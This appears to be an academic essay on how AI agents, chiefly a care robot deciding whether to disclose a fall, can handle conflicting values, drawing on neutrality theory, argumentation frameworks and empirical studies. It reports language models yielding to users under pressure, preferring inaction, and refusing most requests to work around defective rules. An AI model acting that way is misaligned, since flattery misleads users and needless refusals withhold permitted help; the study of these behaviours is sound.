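Political philosophers have argued about the same step for decades when asking whether the state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates several meanings of neutrality. A policy is neutral in effect if, measured from a suitable baseline, it does not make one way of life more successful than its rivals. Almost no policy meets this standard. Even protecting basic liberties makes things harder for dull and unpopular ways of life, which would do better if people could not leave them. The conclusion of the argument above is likewise true, but it applies equally to every rule, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer one rule to another.

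A policy has a neutral justification if the basic reason for it does not involve judging one way of life better than another. A rule can meet this standard even though some value ordering rejects its outcome. So if imposing values means acting on a judgement about them, it doesn't follow from such a rejection that the rule imposes values. But Patten shows that this standard is too easy to meet. Legislators could establish the majority's church without any view on whether its doctrines are true, because they expect it to make the government more respected. The robot's maker could likewise program it never to report anything, because handling the reports would cost money. That would disadvantage every worried daughter, even though the maker made no judgement about privacy.

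Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state does for each side, not how each side fares. Suppose a town opens its field to any group that signs up. The softball players get their games and the few cricketers can't raise a team, but the town has treated both alike. It would not be treating two rival ways of life alike if it taxed the goods one needs at 15 per cent and the goods the other needs at 25 per cent, whatever its reasons and even if nobody changed their habits. A rule for the robot could be neutral in this sense, but it isn't obvious what it should treat alike: the two options, the six orderings or the two women.

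His argument also doesn't fully apply to artificial agents. It rests on people having a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas, and he says that this gives governments a reason to be neutral in a way that individuals do not have. A robot that one family owns looks more like an individual, while a single system that answers millions of families is closer to a government. A rule also imposes values only on people who hold a different ordering. If the mother and the daughter both put privacy first, a rule of staying silent doesn't impose values on either of them.

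Another argument that no rule is neutral concerns the choice of rule instead of its outcomes. Robinson imagines a dispute about whether to require seat belts. The AI system could settle it by combining people's judgements, but some of them may think this is the wrong way to settle moral disputes. The system could treat those views as evidence too, but people could also object to that. Wherever it stops, it relies on a contested assumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* makes the same point, that choosing any procedure brings in moral beliefs. Robinson recommends making the choices with the least moral risk, meaning the least chance of getting something important wrong, but she accepts that this doesn't clearly favour any one kind of solution.

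*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, though the argument for it is in a separate paper. A designer doesn't need to accept that claim. Patten points out that neutrality can itself rest on non-neutral reasons, as when a country stays out of its neighbours' quarrel to keep a third country's friendship. A designer can likewise base the robot's rule on a value such as fairness and be open about it. The worrying rules are those that rank contested values without anyone saying so.

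### Four tests for a hidden value choice

A hidden value choice is an unstated ranking of contested values that a decision rule imposes. One way to find such a ranking is to change something that nobody has offered as a moral reason and see whether the verdict changes. Three of the tests below do this, while the disclosure test concerns what people can find out.

| Test | Question | Illustration |
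|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Does the verdict change if we split one value into two, or merge two into one? | Merge privacy and autonomy into "respect", and a count of orderings goes from four to two for silence to one each. |
| Default | Does it change if a different option counts as doing nothing? | If the robot sends the daughter a nightly log unless it steps in, doing nothing tells her about the fall. |
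| Change of person | Does it change with who counts as the decision-maker? | If the mother puts autonomy first and the daughter puts safety first, naming either of them settles the answer. |
| Disclosure | Can those affected see the ranking and contest it? | The rental agreement says that the resident's privacy comes before her family's wish to know, and the daughter can object before she signs. |

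Relabelling is a fair test because value words have vague boundaries. The encyclopedia notes that "well-being" may be shorthand for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, and that "friendship" may not name one thing either. So there is often no fact about how many values are involved. Relabelling can also change which arguments defeat each other. Suppose the designer says that T and K2 both serve "the mother's welfare", because being safe and running her own life are both good for her. T and K2 now share a value, so they defeat each other under every ordering. Audiences that put privacy first still recommend silence, but those that put welfare first can't decide, and no ordering clearly recommends telling the daughter. The test is fair only when both sets of labels are defensible. Merging safety with the maker's profits would also change verdicts, but that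 would show only that the merger was bad.

The default test comes from the word "baseline" in the definition of neutral effects. Whether a policy helps or harms someone depends on what we compare it with, and engineers often choose that baseline for convenience. Whether the robot leaves the factory with the nightly log switched on has nothing to do with the mother's privacy, but under a rule of doing nothing when in doubt, that setting determines whether the log stays on.

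Change of person is the test most likely to raise a false alarm, because who is deciding is often a good reason for the answer to differ. If Sarah prefers a holiday to a car, she should have the holiday, even if Jeremy would have bought the car. A rule that gives different answers for different people needs a defence of its choice of person, and if it has a good one, it hides nothing. Robinson notices that many proposed systems would decide differently depending on whom their decisions affect, but she treats this mainly as a question of predictability. She sets aside who should count and how much, which is where a hidden ranking is likely to be. In the robot's case, calling the daughter "the customer" would hide such a ranking.

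Disclosure has support from people who disagree about much else. Gabriel argues that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification in settings where egalitarian norms of justice apply. According to *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Gerald Gaus holds that a moral claim is justified only if the people it addresses can validate it. The disclosure test is necessary because a rule can pass the other tests and still hide a ranking of values. Suppose the maker programs the robot always to put safety first and tells nobody. Splitting safety in two, switching the log on or off, or naming a different decision-maker would not change the verdict, yet the rule imposes a ranking in every case. If the maker published the ranking and gave families a way to object, the value choice would remain but would no longer be hidden.

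If the robot waits until the daughter asks and then explains that it has put her mother's privacy above safety, she will guess that something has happened. The robot can avoid this by explaining how it ranks the values in general before any fall.

### Showing people the disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism requires more of an AI system than the right mixture of answers. They respond to a way of measuring pluralism from Sorensen and colleagues (2024), which counts a language model as pluralistic if its answers together cover the reasonable views, if users can steer it towards a chosen view, or if its answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that these are worth measuring, but object that each user sees only their own conversation, and that developers have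 trained their models on human ratings that tend to reward agreement. A model can therefore agree with every user and reproduce the whole range of opinion, while no user meets a view that differs from their own.

They want the disagreement to stay visible within a single conversation, and they name three things a model should do. Scoping means marking a view as one among several. Signalling means naming the conflict when a user's view is in tension with other reasonable views or with the evidence. Repair means changing position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value the user hadn't considered, and not because the user insisted. They combine these in a score. Each time a user presses a contested claim without adding anything new, the reply gets

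S × G × R

where S is 1 if the reply marks the limits of its view, G is 1 if it names the conflict, and R is 1 for a change of position for good reason or a justified refusal to change, one half for a mixed case and 0 for giving in. The conversation's score is the average over such replies. In their example, a user plans to put his whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns him, he tells it to stop being so cautious, and it replies that going ahead makes sense. It scores 0.

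The researchers wrote 198 two-step exchanges of this kind, on subjects from health to personal relationships, and ran all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Both models are now fairly old. Three paid coders who did not know the theory applied the scoring rules.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position made for a reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
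| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Sonnet scored highest (0.34) on disputed matters of fact and lowest (0.14) on personal relationships, where there was often nothing to check. This fits the argument, since the models seemed to keep their positions when they could cite facts and to yield on questions of values.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. By design, only a third of the prompts contain a claim the researchers class as contested. Another third contain broadly correct claims, and the rest contain broadly wrong ones, such as that vaccines cause autism. A model that moves towards a correct claim may just be right, and one that gives in to a false claim has failed at honesty more than at pluralism. The coding also skews the results towards giving in. The coders at first agreed poorly about whether a model had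 changed its position for a reason, so the researchers had them count ambiguous cases as giving in. The paper describes the resulting rates of reasoned change as upper bounds, but that rule makes them too low, if anything.

Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their score, which is that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason. Their coders required a specific piece of evidence, argument or value, supported by a quotation from the reply. A person whose tradition gives authority to elders or to lived experience might judge the same replies differently, so the score could hide a value choice. They suggest reporting it under several stated standards, which would apply the disclosure test to the score itself. They also expect a model trained on the score to learn to add "some say this, others say that" to its answers, whether or not anyone holds those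 views. They concede that showing people a disagreement leaves them to sort it out, which can let a company avoid responsibility when its users have little time, expertise or interest.

Their most useful proposal for an agent that acts is to label each change of position according to whether it followed new evidence or the user's preference. The robot could similarly record which value it put first and on whose authority. The mother could inspect this record, and so could the daughter if the mother agreed. The record would make the robot's choice easier to challenge, but the robot would still have to decide whether to mention the fall. That remains true even if it tells the daughter that it keeps some of her mother's confidences and that reasonable families disagree about this.

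## Acting only on conclusions that every ordering accepts

A cautious designer might have the robot act only on reasons that no ranking of the values would overturn. This is the sceptical stance, and its plainest form is:

The agent takes an action only if some argument for it is objectively accepted, meaning that the argument belongs to every preferred extension under every value ordering considered.

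The plain form is too strict when every ordering supports the same action, such as staying silent, but no single argument for it is accepted under all of them. Ruling out an action that every ordering supports would be perverse, so the agent should also be free to act when each ordering accepts some argument for the action, even if the arguments differ.

This rule is too lax in another respect. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's speed-camera debate includes the argument that cameras should not be installed because they intrude on freedom. Nothing attacks this argument, so every ordering accepts it. But an ordering that puts budget first, then life, then freedom also accepts the argument that cameras save lives, and a government with that ordering would install them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the argument from freedom "ineffective" in this situation, because nothing defeats it but the government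 will not act on it. An agent that ignored this distinction would decide against cameras and claim that everyone agreed. It should therefore count an argument only under the orderings where that argument is effective.

### Justifying an act to everyone

The case for the stance is that an agent acting on an objectively accepted argument can justify the act to any audience. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out, people accept an argument only if it is acceptable on their own value ordering, so a speaker often has to find out how the listener ranks the values, and sometimes has to change that ranking before the argument succeeds. The robot would need to do neither if it had an argument that, in Bench-Capon's words, holds "however one ranks the values involved". It could justify itself to the mother, the daughter or an inspector it had never met. The act would stay justified if the daughter later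 changed her mind about privacy, and nobody could alter the outcome by lying about their values.

The justification may have to differ between audiences, though, even when the conclusion is the same. When Carla is diabetic, both audiences agree that Hal must replace the insulin. If he objects that a person may use someone else's property to save his own life, people who rank property first can answer that he has a duty to make good the loss. People who rank life first have to answer that he is endangering Carla's life, an argument the property-first audience does not accept.

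Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, prove something similar for a system that builds arguments from premises and rules. The arguments that all the agents accept never conflict with one another, but they don't always include a defence against every attack. An agent that explains itself using only these arguments may therefore leave someone's objection unanswered, so it needs a full defence for each audience.

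### When nothing is accepted

In the robot's original case, the set of objectively accepted arguments is empty, so the stance supports neither telling the daughter nor keeping quiet. The robot will still do one or the other, so it needs another rule to choose between them. That rule is usually to do nothing, which looks cautious but doesn't follow from the stance.

Dung's theory has the same gap. Its most cautious method of accepting arguments, called grounded semantics, starts from the unattacked arguments and adds only what they defend. Faced with two arguments that attack each other, it accepts neither. (Being sceptical about facts and credulous about actions fills the gap, but then the credulous half makes the choice.)

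The stance does allow the robot to offer to dial the doctor, but the robot still has no answer for the daughter.

### Asking for less than full agreement

The agent could adopt a weaker stance and rule out only the arguments that no ordering accepts. In the diabetic version of Hal's case, this excludes arguments a and c, so Hal can't claim a right to the insulin on the ground that he is too poor to pay. In the robot's case, it excludes nothing.

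The rule also excludes too few options. Suppose someone proposes locking the mother's bedroom door at night so that she can't fall on the stairs. Despite the obvious objections from autonomy, an ordering that puts safety first keeps the lock on the list until a fact rules it out or somebody objects on grounds of safety, perhaps that she couldn't get out in a fire. Excluding the lock on those grounds is the right result for an odd reason, since most people would object that it imprisons her. The designer could instead exclude such extreme orderings as unreasonable, and should say so openly. The remaining options are those that a credulous agent would permit, and the robot still has to choose among them.

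Another weakening relies on what the parties already agree about. Bench-Capon noticed in 2002 that an argument can fall between objective and subjective acceptance. His example is a ring of seven arguments, each attacking the next: two blue, three red, two green, and back to the first blue, where the colours stand for values. An audience rejects the first blue argument only if it ranks red above green and green above blue. For that audience:

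1. The second blue argument's attack on the first red one fails, so the first red argument stands.
2. It defeats the second red argument, so the third stands.
3. The third red argument defeats the first green one, so the second green argument stands.
4. The second green argument defeats the first blue one.

(The paper gives the ranking as green, red, blue, which looks like a mistake. Under that ranking, the attack in step 3 fails and the first blue argument survives.) Two people who agree that blue outranks green can therefore both accept the first blue argument, even if they never agree on where red ranks.

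In the robot's case, silence is justified if the mother and daughter agree that privacy outranks safety, or agree that autonomy does. Telling requires them to agree that safety outranks both. If they agree only that safety outranks privacy, one of them may still rank autonomy above both, and that ordering recommends silence. Silence needs less agreement because two arguments support it, and either one alone can defeat T.

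Atkinson and Bench-Capon's idea of a critical ranking would help the robot know what to ask. A ranking of two values is critical for an argument if some audience with that ranking accepts the argument and no audience with the reverse ranking does. T has two critical rankings, safety over privacy and safety over autonomy. K1 and K2 have none. When it first arrives, the robot could ask both women whether they accept those two rankings for falls that cause no injury. If both reject the same one, the robot can keep quiet about such a fall for a reason they share.

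Kim and colleagues call any partial ranking of values an audience, but they define objective acceptance using only complete rankings. This matters because an argument that is accepted while two values are unranked may no longer be accepted once an audience ranks them. So the robot should check its arguments under every complete ranking that fits the agreed part, instead of leaving the other values unranked.

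Acting on a shared partial ordering is probably the best of these weaker rules. It ranks some values, but everyone concerned has agreed to the ranking. The agreement has to be sincere, though, and a mother who depends on her daughter's help may agree to a ranking she does not fully accept.

### Overlapping conclusions

People can also agree on the conclusion without agreeing on how to rank any two values. Suppose the mother ranks privacy first, then safety, then autonomy, and the daughter ranks them in the reverse order. Both still accept K1 and K2, and both want the robot to keep quiet. The mother relies on privacy to defeat T, and the daughter relies on autonomy.

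A third weakening is to work out what each affected person accepts and take the overlap. Wallner and colleagues do this by using values as filters. Each agent sets a limit for each value and gives each proposition a weight for that value. If one agent's limits for two values are 2 and 1, and it gives a proposition weights of 3 and 2, the proposition passes. If another agent's limits are 1 and 3 and its weights are 2 and 2, the proposition fails on the second value, so that agent drops it and argues for its negation. Each agent builds its own arguments from what remains, and the collective position is whatever they all accept.

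The overlap is easier to reach than agreement under all six orderings because it involves only the people concerned, but any one person can eliminate it. If the daughter puts safety first, or says she does, she accepts only T and there is no overlap with her mother. The robot is then back at the impasse, and the daughter doesn't get what she wants.

### Comparing the strength of reasons

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) object that taking the overlap is often too conservative. In their example, an autonomous vehicle must either run over a pedestrian or turn and scratch the car. The pedestrian has a very strong argument for turning, and the car's owner has a weak one against. The vehicle should obviously turn, but the overlap might not support either action.

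The objection also applies to the full sceptical stance if it admits an ordering that puts property above life. A defender could exclude that ordering as unreasonable. This helps in the pedestrian case, but part of the problem remains, because an ordering ranks property against life without recording how much of either is at stake. Someone might reasonably object to losing his home to spare a stranger a tiny risk of death, but be ashamed to object to a scratch on his property.

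Their alternative comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who held that an action is permissible if we can justify it to others on principles that no one could reasonably reject. This view, called contractualism, allows only objections that a person makes on her own behalf, about the burden on her rather than total welfare, and in terms that anyone in her position could use.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It treats each pairing of an affected person and a value as a reason, weighted by how strongly the action bears on that value from that person's point of view. It discards reasons whose weight is below a limit. Each remaining reason can support one argument, for or against the action, and the argument takes the reason's weight. When two arguments conflict, an attack succeeds unless the attacking argument weighs less than its target. The procedure never adds weights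 together, so a thousand scratched cars would not outweigh the pedestrian. But a single reason of weight 3 also beats a thousand of weight 2, which is harder to accept.

Their worked example is close to the robot's case. A household agent knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Should it disclose the secret? The limit is 2 throughout, and the weights are:

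| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy weight falls below the limit and drops out. The smoker owns the information, is not the one receiving it and has not consented to disclosure, so the smoker's privacy supports an argument against disclosure, with weight 3. The partner would receive the information and could use it to make better-informed choices, so the partner's autonomy supports an argument for disclosure, with weight 2. The smoker's autonomy passes the limit but supports nothing, because the autonomy rule applies only to the person receiving the information. Since 3 is not less than 2, the argument from privacy defeats the argument from autonomy, and the agent keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented, the argument from privacy would have failed and the agent would have disclosed the information.

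The robot's T doesn't fit this scheme easily. The second fall would happen to the mother, so the daughter can't object to it on her own behalf, though she could appeal to her own worry or her need to plan. It is better to treat the mother's safety as one of the mother's own reasons, to be weighed against her wish for privacy, than to treat T as the daughter's argument. It is hard to see why anyone else's weights should decide between those two reasons.

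The paper offers one worked example and no trial with people, and it states the procedure's limits. The weights come from the people concerned, who could misstate them to control which arguments succeed. A partner who claimed a weight of 4 would get the secret. The link between a heavier weight and a reasonable rejection is also informal, since the procedure doesn't show that a reasonable person could press an objection of weight 3 against one of weight 2. Finally, the procedure gives one verdict on one action and doesn't let anyone reply.

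Scanlon's requirement that anyone in the same position could raise the objection might stop people from exaggerating. The agent would use the weight that a typical person in the smoker's position would give, whatever this smoker says. But someone would have to estimate that weight, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context.

### Whether strengths need a common scale

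Suppose the partner uses bigger numbers, with 2 for privacy, 4 for autonomy and a limit of 4. The same reason still passes and the same one still drops out, so the partner's beliefs have not changed. But because 4 is greater than the smoker's 3, the agent now discloses the secret. The verdict therefore depends on the two people using the same scale. The framework assumes they do, since it places every weight, for every person and every value, in a single total order.

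In Ruth Chang's terms, the reasons must be comparable but can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit, and many pluralists would accept that. The weights also belong to particular facts, so privacy can outweigh the reasons for telling when the secret is about a cigarette but not when it is about an infectious disease. A pluralist who denies only that one ranking is correct for every case can accept this.

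A pluralist who thinks that some reasons are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equal to each other can't accept a total order. The framework can record such a pair only as a tie, in which the two arguments defeat each other and the agent gets no verdict. McKinlay and colleagues allow designers to leave values unranked for this reason. In their sprinkler example, though, this works only because it is raining. On a dry day, with watering and saving water unranked, each option would have an acceptable argument but neither would be sceptically acceptable, so the agent would again get no verdict.

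Even if all reasons are comparable, people may disagree about the comparison. The procedure uses the smoker's and the partner's ratings of only their own reasons. If each rated both, the smoker might give privacy 3 and autonomy 1, while the partner might give autonomy 3 and privacy 2, which would produce two opposed orderings, as at the start. Comparing strengths therefore resolves the pedestrian's case, where almost everyone would agree once they saw the stakes, but where people would still disagree, it reaches a verdict only by relying on somebody's ratings.

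### Where a value choice can hide

The full sceptical stance passes the change-of-person test because it considers every ordering, and none of them belongs to anyone in particular. But its conclusions can change when the values are relabelled. In Hal's case, "life" covers both saving one's own life (a and c) and not endangering other people's (e and f), and these could well be two values. If we split them, an audience that puts saving one's own life first, not endangering others second and property last accepts a, c and e and rejects b. Hal's duty to replace the insulin then no longer holds under every ordering, and no other conclusion does either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reasonably treat the choice of values as part of formulating the problem, but this means that whoever formulates the problem can create or remove a consensus.

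The default test exposes a problem in how some models represent objections. In the speed-camera debate, the arguments against acting attack the arguments for acting, and nothing attacks them in return. A careless sceptic would therefore favour whatever the model counts as not acting. If the proposal were to remove existing cameras, the same way of modelling would favour keeping them.

The overlap depends on who is listed as affected. Each new person can only shrink it, and leaving out the daughter immediately produces silence. A shared partial ordering depends on the same list, so both rules need a public defence of who is on it. The overlap also has a disclosure problem if it follows Wallner and colleagues, who keep each agent's values private, because people can see which arguments everyone accepted but not which values removed the others.

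Comparing strengths does better here, because the values and weights are explicit and people can contest them. It also treats disclosing and not disclosing alike, so the default matters only in a tie. But relabelling the values can change the result. If the designer divides the smoker's privacy into keeping a habit secret and not being judged at home, and gives each a weight of 2, neither beats the partner's autonomy and the agent has no answer.

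The least visible choice is what the framework treats as fact. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues enter the smoker's ownership of the information as an undisputed fact, and the whole argument from privacy depends on it. A partner who shares the flat and breathes the smoke might dispute that. In the robot's case, the daughter could say that news of her mother's falls belongs to the family. But if the designer had already entered the mother as the owner, the daughter could not change that by giving her own reasons more weight.

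## Doing nothing, staying silent or refusing to decide

When no argument holds under every ordering, a cautious robot will probably do nothing and call this abstaining. But "abstaining" can mean withholding a moral judgement, for example by taking no view on whether privacy matters more than safety. It can also mean declining to answer the daughter, or not acting and letting events go as they would have without the robot.

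A robot can withhold judgement and still answer and act. Suppose the mother and daughter agreed, when the robot arrived, that it would report every fall. It then reports this one because they agreed, without needing a view on whether they ranked the values well. Similarly, a bank clerk can send a customer's donation to a political party without judging the customer's choice. Declining to answer is also different from not acting. The robot could refuse to discuss the fall with the daughter but ring the doctor at once. Or it could conclude that the daughter ought to know but do nothing, because its maker gave it no way to send reports.

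Language models sometimes discuss a moral question while withholding judgement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to a panel of models and flagged 4.3% of the main trials as refusals. In 118 of the 121 flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model discussed the question and declined only to score it on a numerical scale. A simple count of refusals would group these replies with "I can't help with that".

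Advice can also be similarly useful when it reaches opposite verdicts. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in 1,000 dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for a good response, such as identifying the relevant considerations and explaining the available options. Other experts then wrote two sets of strong answers to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. The sets scored 0.53 and 0.55.

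The robot has good reason to withhold judgement about which value ordering is right, because the orderings disagree. It needs separate reasons to stay silent or do nothing, because both affect the two women.

### What silence does in the robot's case

K1 and K2 both support saying nothing about the fall. A robot that keeps quiet because it can't decide therefore behaves just like one that puts privacy first, and the daughter can't tell them apart.

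Refusing to answer the daughter's question differs from silence because a refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose the mother falls on one day in a hundred, and the robot refuses to talk about her only on those days. The daughter can then infer a fall from any refusal. The robot could disguise this by also refusing on one ordinary day in ten. It would then refuse on about 10.9 days in every hundred, including the one with a fall, so a refusal would raise the daughter's estimate that her mother fell from 1% to about 9%. Only a robot that refuses every day reveals nothing, but it can never tell the daughter that her mother slept well.

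An occasional refusal is an odd compromise. It reveals part of what the mother wanted to keep private and gives the daughter too little information to prevent a second fall, though it might prompt her to visit.

### Inaction in a model of actions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's method of listing every available action rests on a formal model called an action-based alternating transition system. It has a set of states, each of which is a list of facts that hold at one time. It also has joint actions, each of which gives every agent something to do, and a function that takes a state and a joint action to the next state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a valuation function, which labels each move between states:

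δ(q, q′, v) = +, – or =

Here + means that moving from state q to state q′ promotes value v, – means that it demotes v, and = means that it does neither.

Doing nothing is labelled, like any other action, with the values it promotes or demotes. In the puzzle of the farmer who must cross a river, the first joint action listed is everyone doing nothing. One of the farmer's values is progress, which he demotes by returning to a state he has already been in. Once he has rowed the chicken across, staying put would demote progress, so the model produces an argument against it and he rows back alone.

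The next state depends on what every agent does, so the world can change even if the robot does nothing. If the robot keeps quiet, the mother may sleep through the night, or she may get up in the dark and fall, which would make the new state worse for safety. The robot doesn't control which of these happens.

The difficult part is deciding whether inaction promotes, demotes or is neutral towards each value. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which someone can take a short cut through a neighbour's garden or keep to the ordinary path. The short cut demotes the neighbour's privacy and the ordinary path promotes it, so merely not trespassing counts as promoting a value. A designer who uses this convention for privacy should use it for safety too. If keeping the mother's secret promotes privacy, then failing to warn the daughter demotes safety. The designer could instead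 mark inaction as neutral for every value. However, the critic's questions about harmful side effects apply only when an action demotes a value, so this would protect inaction from those objections, and an agent that avoids demoting values would always choose it.

The value assigned to a refusal can also change completely. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2016) uses the fable in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to give the grasshopper food. On one labelling, refusing promotes the ant's pleasure but sacrifices the grasshopper's life. On another, it promotes justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. But if the ant enjoyed the singing, she owes the grasshopper something in return, and justice favours giving her food.

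*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) raises a more general problem. The labels belong to moves between whole states, so it is unclear which particular fact promotes or demotes a value. If the robot keeps quiet and the mother falls, the new facts are that she is hurt and that nobody had warned her daughter, but only the lack of a warning is the robot's doing.

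### Reasons to make inaction the default

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, holding a swimmer under is worse than failing to throw him a rope, even if he drowns either way. If that is right, the robot should keep quiet, since telling would wrong the mother and silence would only allow a second fall. But some moral theories deny that the difference matters in itself, so a robot that relies on the difference has taken a side. Accepting that it matters doesn't settle every case either. In Jeromela's tunnel example, both audiences accepted that killing by an action is much worse than letting someone die, but one of them would still have changed lanes.

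The argument also fails when the agent has a duty to protect someone. A lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying he merely allowed a drowning, and a robot that a family hired to watch for falls is more like a lifeguard than a passer-by. The argument fails too if the agent created the danger, for example if the mother tripped over the robot's charging cable.

Another reason for inaction is that it is easier to reverse. The robot can tell the daughter tomorrow, but it can't take back what it has told her. Waiting a day is worthwhile, on a simple view, if

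p × B > q × L

where p is the chance that the day brings information that would change the decision, B is the benefit of the better decision, q is the chance of a second fall that day which a warning would have prevented, and L is the loss from that fall. The chance p may be small, because another day won't reveal which ordering is right, though it might reveal that the doctor has dealt with the risk. And since B and L must be on one scale, the robot usually can't do the sum without weighing privacy against safety. It can avoid this only when the risk of waiting is close to zero, and then most people would be happy to wait.

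Silence can also be hard to reverse, because a daughter who later learns that the robot knew the answer when she asked may never trust it again. In some cases, delay is irreversible too. Suppose Hal waits on Carla's doorstep for permission to take her insulin. He may die before she gets home, whereas he could probably replace the insulin if he took it.

A third defence of inaction is that an agent without authority shouldn't intervene. A stranger who saw the mother fall would have no right to ring her daughter. But nobody authorised the robot to rank privacy above safety either. If the point is that only the mother may share news of her health, it repeats K1, and the robot shouldn't count it twice as a reason for caution. The robot also differs from the stranger because the daughter has asked it a question and it may be the only witness.

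A maker could enforce limited authority by leaving out the ability to report. Bench-Capon and Modgil object to this kind of design with the example of a town that puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park. When someone has a heart attack there, the ambulance can't get in, and the bollards damage the safety they were meant to protect. They also quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need, with no other remedy, may lawfully take another's property. Lack of authority is a good reason for inaction when someone with authority can act in time, and a poor one when nobody else can. (Asking such a person and waiting for the answer is a separate option.)

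The last argument is that a mistake in a robot's software harms every family that has the robot, while a carer's mistake harms only one. This is true, but it applies equally to mistaken silence. Suppose 100,000 robots each see one harmless fall a year, and in one case in fifty a warning would prevent a serious second fall. If they all tell, they break 100,000 confidences. If they all keep quiet, 2,000 people have a serious fall that a warning would have prevented.

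When many machines make the same choice, their number favours inaction if people can make up for what the machines fail to do but can't undo what they did. If a faulty update made every robot ring the emergency services at once, the calls would block the lines for everyone, whereas people could still make their own calls if the robots did nothing. This stops being true once people rely on the machine, as when a neighbour who used to look in every morning has stopped coming because the robot is there. The risk of copied errors is a reason for variety rather than for doing nothing. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that some diversity in agents' value orderings may be useful, partly because a single ordering would impose the designer's view on everyone.

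### Whether language models prefer inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. It is hard to measure with the usual dilemmas. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) describes these as cases where acting breaks a moral rule to prevent greater harm. Someone who declines to act may therefore be following the rule or may just prefer not to act.

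Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting would break a rule, so following rules can't be the whole explanation. The result also held in two more studies, one with 474 people and another with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

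The researchers then compared versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version its developers had tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version before tuning did not. This suggests that a chatbot's preference for inaction comes from what developers and users rewarded. The study did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) in effect applies the default test to 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. The friend waits for the driver's word in one version, and in the other he will go ahead unless the driver stops him. A model that favors putting the deer down should advise the driver to give the word in the first version and not to stop the friend in the second. A model that advises against acting in both versions favors doing nothing, whatever happens to the deer.

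Lee and colleagues had a model respond to 680 ambiguous dilemmas as five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the dilemmas in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. Eight models then answered yes or no to two versions of each dilemma. On average they said no to both versions 30% of the time, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The average was about 12% on the excluded dilemmas. So the models leaned towards inaction more where moral theories disagreed, which is roughly where an impasse arises.

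The researchers also tried four instructions meant to reduce the bias. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against your first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
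| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Asking the models to imagine the opposite default almost doubled the bias. A designer should therefore pose the question separately under each default, rather than expect an agent to run the default test in its own reasoning.

"Bias" may be the wrong word for some of these answers. Someone who thinks it is wrong to interfere could say no to both versions of the deer case on principle. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better, so it is safer to read it as a measure of how much a verdict depends on the default. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that someone must decide which biases a model should keep, so correcting the models would also be a moral choice. The forced answers are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness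 of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

### Who pays for a refusal

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models refuse to help users get round rules. The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 requests for such help. Some of the rules were fair. The others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or should have allowed an exception. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. They counted a reply as a refusal, however sympathetic, if it left the user unable to do what they had asked about.

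The models refused 75.4% of the requests about defective rules, and 59.6% of the subset that needed no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining to help, rather than simply withholding judgement. The automated judge that sorted the replies tended to overcount these cases.

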